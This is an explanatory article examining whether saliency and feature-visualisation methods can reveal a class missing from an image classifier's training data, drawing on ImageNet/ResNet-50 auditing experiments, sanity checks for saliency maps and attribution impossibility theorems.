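# Can visualisation methods detect a missing class or an unseen data regime in a trained classifier?

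## What a missing class or an unseen data regime does to a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class, such as "backpack" or "harmonica", from a fixed list. Developers train it by adjusting millions of numerical parameters until its answers agree with the labels on a large collection of images, so its behaviour depends on what that collection contained. If a class on the list had no training images, it is a missing class. If a class had training images of only one kind, such as photos taken by day or with every face blurred, then any other kind of image of that class belongs to an unseen data regime. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, depicts the training set as a shaded region with holes where a class, or some of the variety within a class, has no samples.

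Visualisation methods are commonly used to inspect trained classifiers. Some produce an explanation map, a heatmap over an input image that marks the parts that influenced the output. Others synthesise an image that strongly excites some part of the network. Whether either can reveal a gap in the training data depends on how the gap affects the network internally, and for a missing class a few lines of algebra give much of the answer.

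### From pixels to a class

Most image classifiers have two parts. A feature extractor, made of many layers, turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features. A final linear layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit. If h stands for the features, class k has a weight vector w_k and a single number b_k, the bias, and its logit is

z_k = w_k · h + b_k.

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each one and divides by the total:

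p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C)),

where C is the number of classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to one, so the classifier has no way of answering "none of these".

Training uses a penalty called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Gradient descent calculates how the penalty changes with each parameter, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this many times for the whole collection.

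Much of the evidence on missing classes comes from one data set, ImageNet, and one network, ResNet-50. The benchmark version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which are used for testing. ResNet-50 has 50 layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the family of networks it belongs to, in which shortcut connections add the input of each block of layers to its output.

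### Three kinds of gap

A class such as "backpack" is missing, in the strict sense, if the classifier has a weight vector and a logit for it but no training image had that label. A class outside the label set has no output at all, so any label the classifier gives to its images is wrong. In an unseen data regime, every class had training images, but those images were too similar.

Whether a missing class counts as a fault depends partly on whether the developers meant the classifier to handle it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's intended domain, while a rare European sign with only a handful of training images is inside that domain but poorly covered by the data. They note that the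 detector can also fail on a sign that was in the training images, because the training settings left it unlearned. They describe a change of data regime as covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is deployed at night.

### Why overall accuracy hides the gap

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class, so a classifier that gets every image of one class wrong loses at most 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. The loss is usually smaller, because a normal ResNet-50 would classify only about three quarters of those 50 images correctly, and because some images of other classes that it would have mistaken for the missing class are now classified correctly. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained ResNet-50s without the images of one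 class and found a negligible effect on overall accuracy and an accuracy of 0 on the missing class.

A drop of that size is lost in the ordinary variation between training runs. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, with about 0.5 between the best and worst runs. Most of this variation is chance that comes from testing on a finite set of images. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 1,000 smaller ResNets on ImageNet and estimated that their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only 0.034 points. The drop from a missing class would stand out a little against that variation, at around twice the normal spread. But anyone with that many labelled images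 would do better to compute accuracy for each class, since it would be zero for the missing one.

Even the small drop disappears if the test set is missing the same data as the training set, which is likely when both came from the same source. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, leaving out one class at a time. Accuracy on the remaining nine classes averaged 94.83%, compared with 94.74% for networks trained on all ten.

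The same thing happens with a data regime, such as blurred faces. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) found at least one face in 17% of the images, although only three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of people. Blurring the faces in both training and validation images lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.5% to 75.0%. The loss was concentrated in a few classes. For harmonica, which people hold to the mouth, the share of images with the right class among the top five guesses dropped by 8.93 points, averaged over several network designs. These figures measure the effect of losing the detail that blurring removes, not how well a network trained on blurred faces handles clear ones.

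Accuracy by class can also be misleading about where the problem lies. In the same experiments, accuracy on Eskimo dogs fell by 12.8 points and accuracy on Siberian huskies rose by 16.9, although most images of either breed contain no human face. The breeds look so alike that the classifier's choice between them is close to arbitrary, and training on blurred images happened to shift it towards huskies. The difference nearly disappeared when Yang and colleagues measured top-five accuracy.

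### What training does to an empty slot

Take one training image with features h. The derivative of the cross-entropy penalty with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − 1 if k is the correct class and p_k if it is not, as *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) sets out. The logit depends on w_k through h, so the gradient for the weights is that same number times h. With step size η, a class that is not the correct one therefore changes by

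w_k ← w_k − η p_k h and b_k ← b_k − η p_k,

while the correct class moves the other way, by η(1 − p_k)h. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, call the two movements pushing and pulling. They were studying phones and hospitals that train a shared model, each on its own incomplete set of classes, and their observation carries over directly. An ordinary class gets pulled by its own images and pushed by everyone else's. An empty slot is never the correct class, so only the pushing remains.

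The step also changes the logit of class k for other images. For an image with features h′, the change is −η p_k (h · h′ + 1). ResNet-50's features cannot be negative, because each block ends by replacing negative numbers with zero and the network then averages the results. So h · h′ is zero or more, and the step lowers the logit for every possible image, including photographs of the missing class. This calculation treats the feature extractor as fixed during the step, although it actually changes too. If a network's features can be negative, the logit may not fall for every image.

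In a small example, a classifier has three classes, A, B and an empty slot K, and all its weights and biases start at 0. It trains on an image of class A with features (1, 2). All logits are 0, so each class has probability 1/3. After one update with a step size of 0.3, the weights of K are −0.3 × 1/3 × (1, 2) = (−0.1, −0.2) and its bias is −0.1. Its logit on that image is then −0.1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.6. The logit of A rises to 1.2, and the logit of B falls to −0.6, the same as K's.

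B and K diverge when the classifier trains on an image of B, say with features (2, 1). Both score −0.5 on it before the step, and afterwards B scores about 1.02 and K about −0.78. B's score recovers each time one of its own images turns up, but K's never recovers because the training data has no images of K.

Real training also involves momentum and weight decay, and Denain and Steinhardt's models used both. Momentum makes each step a running sum of earlier gradients. For an empty slot these all point the same way, so momentum alone changes the speed of the updates but not their direction. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, and once the weights of K are negative, shrinking them raises the logit. At the models' decay setting of 0.0001 this effect is tiny at first, but the gradient's downward push on the logit is proportional to p_k, which shrinks as the logit falls. Late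 in training the two effects can balance, and some steps may raise the logit slightly.

When several classes are missing, weight decay can also make their weight vectors nearly identical. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) proved in *To See the Unseen* that the weight vectors of two labels absent from the data move closer together at every step of gradient descent once r²p < λ. Here r bounds the length of the feature vector, p is the highest probability that either label receives on the training data, and λ is the strength of the decay. They studied language models and also observed this collapse among the 99 reserved vocabulary entries in the Gemma 3 models. If this also holds for image classifiers, the logits of two missing classes would do little to distinguish them.

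### Where the images go

The probability that the empty slot does not receive goes mostly to classes that look similar. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues left automobiles out of CIFAR-10, the networks classified most automobiles as trucks. The researchers then fitted a simple rule that separates trucks from everything else by the truck logit alone, and it accepted 90.10% of the automobile images as trucks. Rules fitted in the same way accepted 74.87% of beavers as shrews in CIFAR-100 and 74.61% of handwritten eights as threes. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) gives an example from segmentation, where a network labels each pixel. A network trained without dogs labelled a dog as cat or cow rather than background.

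A classifier can give the wrong answer with high confidence. Softmax compares logits only with one another, so if a picture of an automobile gets logits of 6 for truck, 2 for ship and −5 for automobile, a class with no training examples, the classifier outputs "truck" at 98%. The same can happen with classes outside the label set. Valdenegro-Toro took a network trained on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, and for some of them its output showed very little uncertainty.

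For any method that draws pictures from features, it also matters how much of the damage reaches the feature extractor. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) retrained networks without certain classes, froze them, and then fitted a new linear layer on the features using labelled images of every class. On the 100-class data, the new layer recognised 75.50% of the images from the missing classes, against 4.61% when the features came from a network with random weights. More accurate networks gave better recovery. Features learned for other classes evidently work quite well for recognising a class that was absent when the network was trained.

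Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues seem to report the opposite, since automobiles and trucks merge into one cluster in their two-dimensional plot of the features. Both findings can be true, because a two-dimensional projection may blur a distinction that a linear layer trained with labels in the full feature space can still pick out. A missing class probably damages the final layer badly but does fairly little damage to the feature extractor.

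### Detecting, localising and naming a gap

"Finding the gap" can mean three things, and a method may do one without the others. Detection means recognising that a model as a whole differs from normal models. Localisation means identifying which input images the model handles abnormally (in computer vision, the word more often means finding where an object is in an image). Naming the gap means saying what is missing, such as backpacks or unblurred faces.

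Denain and Steinhardt's detection method needs reference models of the same design that were trained normally. They used twelve ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed. The method needs no labels or prior suspicion, and they drew 50 images at random. The need for reference models limits the method, because anyone who can train a dozen complete models usually has the data that the suspect model lacked. Denain and Steinhardt also concede that a large new model may have no normal counterparts.

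The localisation test also uses the reference models, and the images under examination must include some of the affected kind. In an experiment, the researchers include them deliberately, but in practice an investigator would need some suspicion of where the problem lies to think of including them. Identifying what is missing takes more information. If the classifier has an output for a class that had no training images, per-class accuracy on labelled images of every class will reveal it, and no visualisation is needed. Without those labelled images, an investigator needs a list of candidate classes to try, or has to recognise what the flagged images have in common.

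Papers usually report localisation results as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. For example, if a method gives two abnormal images the scores 1.4 and 1.1, and two normal images 1.2 and 0.9, the abnormal image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 1.1 against 1.2, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect method reaches 1, guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a value near 0 means that normal images almost always score higher than abnormal ones.

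A score of 0.75 on four images is weak evidence, since a random ordering scores at least that high one time in three. Denain and Steinhardt used 40 abnormal and 40 normal images per test, and treated scores between 0.4 and 0.6 as indistinguishable from chance. The standard formula for samples of that size gives a slightly wider range, about 0.37 to 0.63.

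## How explanation pictures are computed and why they stay plausible

A missing class probably damages a network's final layer much more than its feature extractor, so it matters whether computing a picture involves that layer. Denain and Steinhardt tested five widely used methods. Four of them, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, take a trained network, an image and a class, and produce an explanation map. The fifth, caricatures, takes a network, an image and a layer, and produces a new image. None of the five uses the training data.

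### Guided backpropagation

The simplest explanation map is the plain gradient. For each pixel x_i, it shows ∂z_k/∂x_i, the rate at which the logit of class k changes with that pixel's value. Backpropagation computes this gradient by starting with the weight vector w_k, which is the gradient of the logit with respect to the features, and working back layer by layer to the pixels.

Between layers, most image classifiers apply a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In plain backpropagation, a gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the number that entered it on the way forward was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced guided backpropagation to visualise the features that a network has learned. It adds the condition that the gradient itself must be positive:

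R_below = R_above if a > 0 and R_above > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here a is the input to the ReLU, R_above is the gradient arriving from the layer above, and R_below is the gradient passed to the layer below. If three ReLUs received 2, −1 and 3 in the forward pass, and the gradients 0.5, 0.4 and −0.7 arrive in the backward pass, plain backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0 and −0.7, while guided backpropagation passes on 0.5, 0 and 0. Guided backpropagation maps show crisp outlines where plain gradients often look like noise. A missing class could alter such a map through w_k, where the calculation begins, or through changes in the layers below.

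### Integrated Gradients

A gradient can be zero even though the pixel matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, moves from it to the real image x in a straight line, and averages the gradients along the way:

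IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα,

where F is the output that the map explains. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in output. For a real network, software approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If F is the logit of a missing class, their sum is the amount by which the image raises that logit above its value for the black image, and that amount might be unusually small or negative. A viewer would not notice, because software normally scales a map to a fixed range before displaying it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that this scaling hides the sum.

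The baseline also affects the picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists it among the hidden choices that a result depends on. With a black baseline, the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so the black parts of an object get no attribution however much the classifier relies on them. The same factor copies the photograph's brightness pattern into the map.

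Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients because it satisfies a set of axioms, and they argued that these axioms identify it uniquely. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claim. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gave four sets of axioms that each identify it uniquely within a class of methods. These axioms govern how to divide an output among the pixels, and they hold equally for a trained network and one with random weights.

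### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, which still records where in the image each feature occurs. The output of this layer is a stack of grids called feature maps. In ResNet-50 each grid has 7 × 7 cells. Let A_m(i, j) be the value of feature map m in cell (i, j), and Z the number of cells. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first average the gradient of the logit over the cells of each feature map:

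α_{k,m} = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} ∂z_k/∂A_m(i, j).

They then use these averages as weights, add up the feature maps and keep the positive part:

L_k(i, j) = max(0, Σ_m α_{k,m} A_m(i, j)).

Enlarging this small grid to the size of the photograph gives a blurry heatmap. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the heatmap, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map, which adds fine detail inside the highlighted regions.

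In a network like ResNet-50, the formula becomes much simpler. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map into a single feature, h_m = (1/Z) Σ_{i,j} A_m(i, j), and the final layer computes z_k = Σ_m w_{k,m} h_m + b_k. Raising one cell of feature map m by a small amount raises h_m by 1/Z of that amount, and so raises the logit by w_{k,m}/Z of it. The gradient is therefore w_{k,m}/Z in every cell, and its average over the cells is the same. Putting this into the formula for the heatmap gives

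L_k(i, j) = (1/Z) max(0, Σ_m w_{k,m} A_m(i, j)).

Selvaraju and colleagues derive the same result and note that the constant 1/Z drops out when software scales the map for display. So in these networks a Grad-CAM map is the positive part of a weighted sum of the feature maps, where the weights are the class's final-layer weights. A missing class greatly changes the final-layer weights, but mainly those for its own output.

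### Caricatures

Let f_ℓ(x) be the list of activations that image x produces at layer ℓ. A caricature of x is an image x′ that makes the dot product f_ℓ(x′) · f_ℓ(x) as large as possible, so it excites the same units as x, only more strongly. Denain and Steinhardt ran 512 optimisation steps with the Lucent library, using its default settings to keep the results from turning into noise.

The caricatures cover seven layers, all before the final linear layer. The formula includes no class or logit, so the weights of an empty class slot don't affect the picture. A missing class can show up only if its absence changes the feature extractor. An unseen data regime may be easier to detect there, since a network trained on blurred faces is less likely to develop features for eyes and mouths.

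A simplified case suggests that a caricature can be recognisable even if the network has learned nothing. Suppose the layer is linear, f_ℓ(x) = Wx, and x′ must have a fixed length. The dot product is then x′ · (WᵀWx), which is largest when x′ points in the direction of WᵀWx. If W has many rows of independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, WᵀW is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the caricature is close to a copy of x. Real layers are not linear, so this calculation cannot predict what an untrained ResNet-50 would produce.

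### Explaining the top predicted class

Four of the methods need a target class, and Denain and Steinhardt always used the one with the highest logit. For an image of a missing class, the highest logit usually belongs to a similar-looking class. For example, the CIFAR-10 networks trained without automobiles would mostly produce maps for "truck" when shown an automobile. Such a map depends on a well-trained class and on features that the object excites strongly, not on the missing class's weights.

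A small example shows the effect on Grad-CAM. Suppose a network has two feature maps, and for a photograph of a dog their values are (2, 1) on the dog and (0.1, 0.2) on the background. A normal network recognises the breed, for which its weights are (1.0, 0.8), so its Grad-CAM map is 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8 on the dog and 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26 on the background. A faulty network was trained without images of this breed and predicts a similar breed that it was trained on, with weights (0.9, 0.9). If its features are the same, its map is 2.7 on the dog and 0.27 on the background. After each map is scaled so that the dog has the value 1, the background is 0.09 in the normal network's map and 0.10 in the faulty network's. Both maps therefore highlight the dog, even though the faulty network was never trained on its breed.

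A map for the missing class could look different. In the earlier training example, the empty slot K had weights of (−0.1, −0.2) after one step. With those weights, the sum is −0.4 on the dog and −0.05 on the background, so taking the positive part leaves a blank map. Guided backpropagation would also produce a blank map, because the first ReLU on the backward pass blocks every negative gradient. In a real network, some of the slot's weights may remain positive, and scaling the map for display could then make faint values look bright. An investigator could look for blank maps by computing one for each of the 1,000 classes, but reading the logits or weights directly would be easier and lose less information.

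Discarding negative values helps the maps locate objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues skipped that step and used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the error rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They also showed that Grad-CAM can separate classes within one photograph, marking the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog beside it for "boxer". Cats and dogs activate different features, whereas two similar breeds share most of theirs.

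### Maps of networks that learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation maps depend at all on what a network has learned. In their random-weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working from the final layer back to the first, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They randomised their largest network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, in 17 stages.

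The researchers counted plain gradients and Grad-CAM as passing because their maps changed when layers of the network were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random.

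Grad-CAM's pass depends partly on the similarity measure. Its scores stayed high on one measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images. The two methods that failed also kept high SSIM scores.

The random-label test comes closer to the problem of a missing class, because the network is trained, but on data with no usable relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of small images of digits and clothing, then trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Plain gradients changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a digit. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the digit's shape clearly, and the researchers thought an analyst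 could mistake them for maps from a properly trained network.

Integrated Gradients pictures stay plausible largely because the formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline, and a photograph multiplied by random numbers still resembles the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying a fixed image by random values. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially for mostly black images, such as pictures of digits.

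They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions and uses no classifier or training data. The detector's output looked very similar to maps from guided backpropagation. Since an object's edges usually lie on the object, a viewer who already knows the right answer can easily take highlighted edges for the reason behind a prediction.

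### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain mathematically how a network with random weights can produce a recognisable picture. They consider a network with one layer of small filters, a ReLU and a final linear layer. They draw all its weights independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

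Let y be a small patch of the image, w the weights of a filter, and v the weight that connects the filter's response on this patch to the logit. The response passes the ReLU only if w · y > 0. If it does, backpropagation adds v × w to the map at that patch. Guided backpropagation does the same but leaves out every filter whose v is negative.

The filters with w · y > 0 all point at least slightly towards the patch. Their sideways components differ at random and cancel in the average, leaving something proportional to the patch itself. For guided backpropagation, the average contribution of a filter is

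E[max(v, 0)] × E[w · 1(w · y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) × (c/√(2π)) × y/‖y‖,

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and ‖y‖ is the length of y. The patches together make up a copy of the image. In the plain gradient, v is negative as often as positive, so the contributions cancel and only noise remains. Nie and colleagues' first theorem accordingly states that, with a sufficiently large number of filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it explains. Their second theorem states that the plain gradient approaches random noise.

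Small filters help because fewer random vectors are needed to average out in a small space. About a thousand random colour filters of 3 × 3 pixels are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In an experiment, a network without local filters could not match the picture from a convolutional network with 64 filters, even with 70,000 hidden units.

In a trained network, the filters are no longer random and the recovery is only partial. First-layer filters respond mainly to edges, so featureless patches drop out and the guided map looks like a clean line drawing. Nie and colleagues found that the map hardly depends on the class. In VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, it looked almost the same whether the last few layers had trained or random weights. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. This changed the plain gradient a great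 deal but barely changed the guided map.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related problem in a wider family of methods that replace the gradient with their own score. Several of these methods pass back only positive scores, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Repeating this multiplication tends to erase differences between the starting scores. For example, the matrix with rows (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3) turns the score vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67) after one multiplication, and into about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52) after three.

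Sixt and colleagues proved that the product of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The proof requires the sequence of matrices to have a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Once the product has converged, the final layer can change only the scale or sign of the map.

The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which is not linear, but the researchers found the same convergence by experiment. They replaced the scores at the final layer with random vectors and followed them back towards the image in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For guided backpropagation and most of the other modified methods, the vectors ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. These methods therefore lose most of the information about the layer that a missing class damages most. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM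 do not have this particular flaw.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticises these theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new. It proposes that the maps represent the information in the input that the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. That would change how to read a guided map, but it would not make the map more useful for finding a missing class. The paper starts from the premise that such maps often look nearly identical after the network's weights are randomised.

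### Replies to the sanity checks

Part of the original result came from a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed. The bug left the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM unchanged when the early layers became random. In the corrected test, these maps do change at that stage. They still stay the same when only the last layer is random, which matters more for missing classes.

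Sixt and colleagues also revised the tests. Some methods only reversed the sign of the map when the last layer was randomised, so they compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse and kept the higher similarity. They also added a more direct test that compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The two maps were almost identical for the methods that converge, with an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods.

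Yona and Greenfeld raised a more fundamental objection in 2021, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023). They argued that failing the random-weight test shows that, for a particular combination of method and task, the network's design is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation, but does not prove that the method generally ignores the weights. Adebayo and colleagues had made a similar point earlier, noting that an untrained convolutional network already processes images in a structured way and that a map may reflect that structure.

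The objection is a good reason not to reject a method for every purpose. But it does little to defend guided backpropagation here, because the method failed on recognising objects in photographs with a convolutional network, the same task that an investigator of a missing class would face.

Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a method can detect a missing class. Randomising a layer destroys everything the layer has learned, while leaving out one of 1,000 classes changes very little. Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but neither it nor the other four methods detected any of Denain and Steinhardt's models with a missing class.

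### Finding objects of untrained classes

Marking the object, as a good explanation map should, may not require any training on the object's class. In *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) trained a classifier alongside a separate network, the mapper, which was meant to mark every part of an image that any classifier could use. The mapper learned to choose regions whose removal left the classifier as uncertain as possible, with a penalty for marking too much. The classifier learned to use whatever evidence remained, so the mapper had to learn to mark that evidence too.

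To test the mapper on unfamiliar objects, the researchers divided the ImageNet classes into six groups of different sizes (group A has 50 classes and group F has 200) and left some groups out of the training of both networks. They then drew a box around the largest marked region and counted how often the box missed the object.

| Groups with training images | Error on group A | Error on group F |
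|---|---|---|
| A to F | 35.6% | 36.7% |
| B to F | 36.7% | 37.0% |
| C to F | 38.2% | 37.8% |
| D to F | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| E and F | 39.5% | 38.7% |
| F only | 46.5% | 41.3% |

Leaving out group A raised the error on its objects by 1.1 percentage points. Part of that increase probably comes from having less training data, because the error on the other five groups also rose, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. A clear gap between groups the networks had trained on and groups they hadn't appeared only when they trained on group F alone, a fifth of the classes. Compared with full training, the error then rose by 10.9 points on group A and 4.6 points on group F.

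These figures do not directly measure any of the five methods, because the mapper was itself trained to find objects and was designed not to depend on any one classifier, whereas Grad-CAM and the others compute a map from one fixed classifier. The experiment still shows that a network can learn to find objects in general, and that a heatmap on the right object is poor evidence that the object's class was in the training data.

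The best-looking maps may also be the least informative about a particular classifier. When Żołna and colleagues trained the mapper against a single fixed classifier, its boxes missed the object in 53.5% of images, compared with 36.1% for the best version trained with a changing classifier. Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, argue more generally that pursuing precise maps can lead to an explanation of an ideal classifier instead of the actual one. For example, a panda on a chair and a queen on a throne may produce similar maps if their silhouettes are similar, although the classifier treats the two images very differently. Their argument is theoretical and does not establish how often this happens, but they observe that methods aiming at more precise maps fail the sanity checks more often.

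### What attributions cannot settle

Some limits apply even to methods that depend on the whole network. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another popular method, meet both conditions.

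An example with a single feature shows what can go wrong. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. One model is f(x) = x. Another rises as 3x up to x = 0.5 and then falls as 2 − x. Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at the input, increasing the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

The main theorem extends this to models with many features. A user chooses one feature, an interval around its current value, and two ways in which the output might depend on the feature within that interval, such as rising or falling. The user then decides between them from the attribution alone, by any rule. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models of the first kind, that the rule identifies them correctly, and sensitivity is the same for the second kind. The theorem states that

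specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin.

Two conditions must hold. First, the feature must be able to take a continuous range of values extending beyond the interval on both sides, and the baseline must have some probability of falling within that range but outside the interval. Second, the set of possible models must include every function that behaves in the chosen way inside the interval and consists of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions if the chosen behaviour is piecewise linear.

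The theorem describes the worst case, which ordinary training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several data sets and tested the methods on them. On images, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, plain gradients and two other local methods were all close to random guessing. The tests covered individual pixels, while people normally look at whole regions of a map. The researchers also proved that the plain gradient gives the right answer for sufficiently small changes to a feature.

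None of this directly concerns missing classes, and the theorem does not cover Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation. But if we cannot tell from an attribution whether a pixel raises or lowers an output, the attribution is weak evidence of which classes had training images.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that there are equally good models that differ in which feature matters more. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so two normally trained networks can have different maps even if neither is faulty. An unusual map is therefore evidence of a gap only if it differs from maps from normally trained networks by more than those maps differ from one another.

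## Testing whether the pictures reveal an abnormal model

Denain and Steinhardt published their comparison of abnormal and normal models in June 2022 and revised it in May 2023. No later study seems to have repeated it on missing classes with more models.

### The models and the images

The researchers compared the twelve reference models, which differ only in their random seed, with 24 anomalous models of seven types. Some of these depart drastically from normal training. An adversarially trained network learns from images altered to cause mistakes, and a shape-biased network relies on outlines where a normal one relies heavily on texture. Other anomalies affect only certain inputs. A network with a backdoor gives an attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the image. Three models were each trained without images of a different class (backpack, academic gown or Welsh springer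 spaniel), and one was trained on images with blurred faces.

The drastic cases are a control. If a method could not tell even an adversarially trained network from a normal one, its failure to detect a missing class would reveal little about missing classes in particular.

Interpreting the missing-class models depends partly on whether they kept an output for the omitted class. Their accuracy of 0 on that class does not settle this, because a network with 999 outputs cannot predict "backpack" and a network that kept the output would almost never predict it. Denain and Steinhardt released the weights of all 36 models, so anyone can check by counting the rows of the final layer's weight matrix. If there are 999, the count alone shows that a class is missing. The pictures would probably look much the same either way, because the maps explain the top predicted class, which is hardly ever the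 omitted one.

With 1,000 classes, the detection test's 50 random images have about a 95% chance of including no backpacks. The test therefore mostly measures whether leaving out backpacks changes the pictures for other classes, such as dogs and boats. This is demanding but realistic, since an investigator who does not know what is missing cannot choose images of it. The blurred-face model had a better chance of being detected, because eight or nine of 50 random ImageNet images would contain a face.

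### The anomaly score

Denain and Steinhardt compared pictures mainly with LPIPS, a distance designed to agree with people's judgements of how alike two images look. LPIPS passes both images through a pretrained network and measures how much their activations differ at several layers. The two pictures always came from the same method and the same photograph, so only the model being visualised differed.

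For a model f and an image x, the anomaly score is

a(f, x) = D(f, x) / D_ref(x).

D(f, x) is the average distance between the picture from f and the pictures from the reference models, and D_ref(x) is the average distance between the pictures from two reference models. A score near 1 means f differs from the reference models about as much as they differ from one another. The researchers combined the scores for the 50 images into one score per model. They counted a model as detected only if it scored higher than all twelve reference models.

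Suppose there are three reference models, A, B and C, and a single image. The distance between the pictures from A and B is 0.20, between A and C 0.22, and between B and C 0.24, so the average is 0.22. A's average distance to the other two is 0.21, and dividing this by 0.22 gives A a score of 0.95. B scores 1.00 and C scores 1.05. A new model whose picture is on average 0.22 from the three reference pictures scores 1.0, below C's 1.05, and passes as normal. If its average distance were 0.42, it would score 1.9 and the method would flag it.

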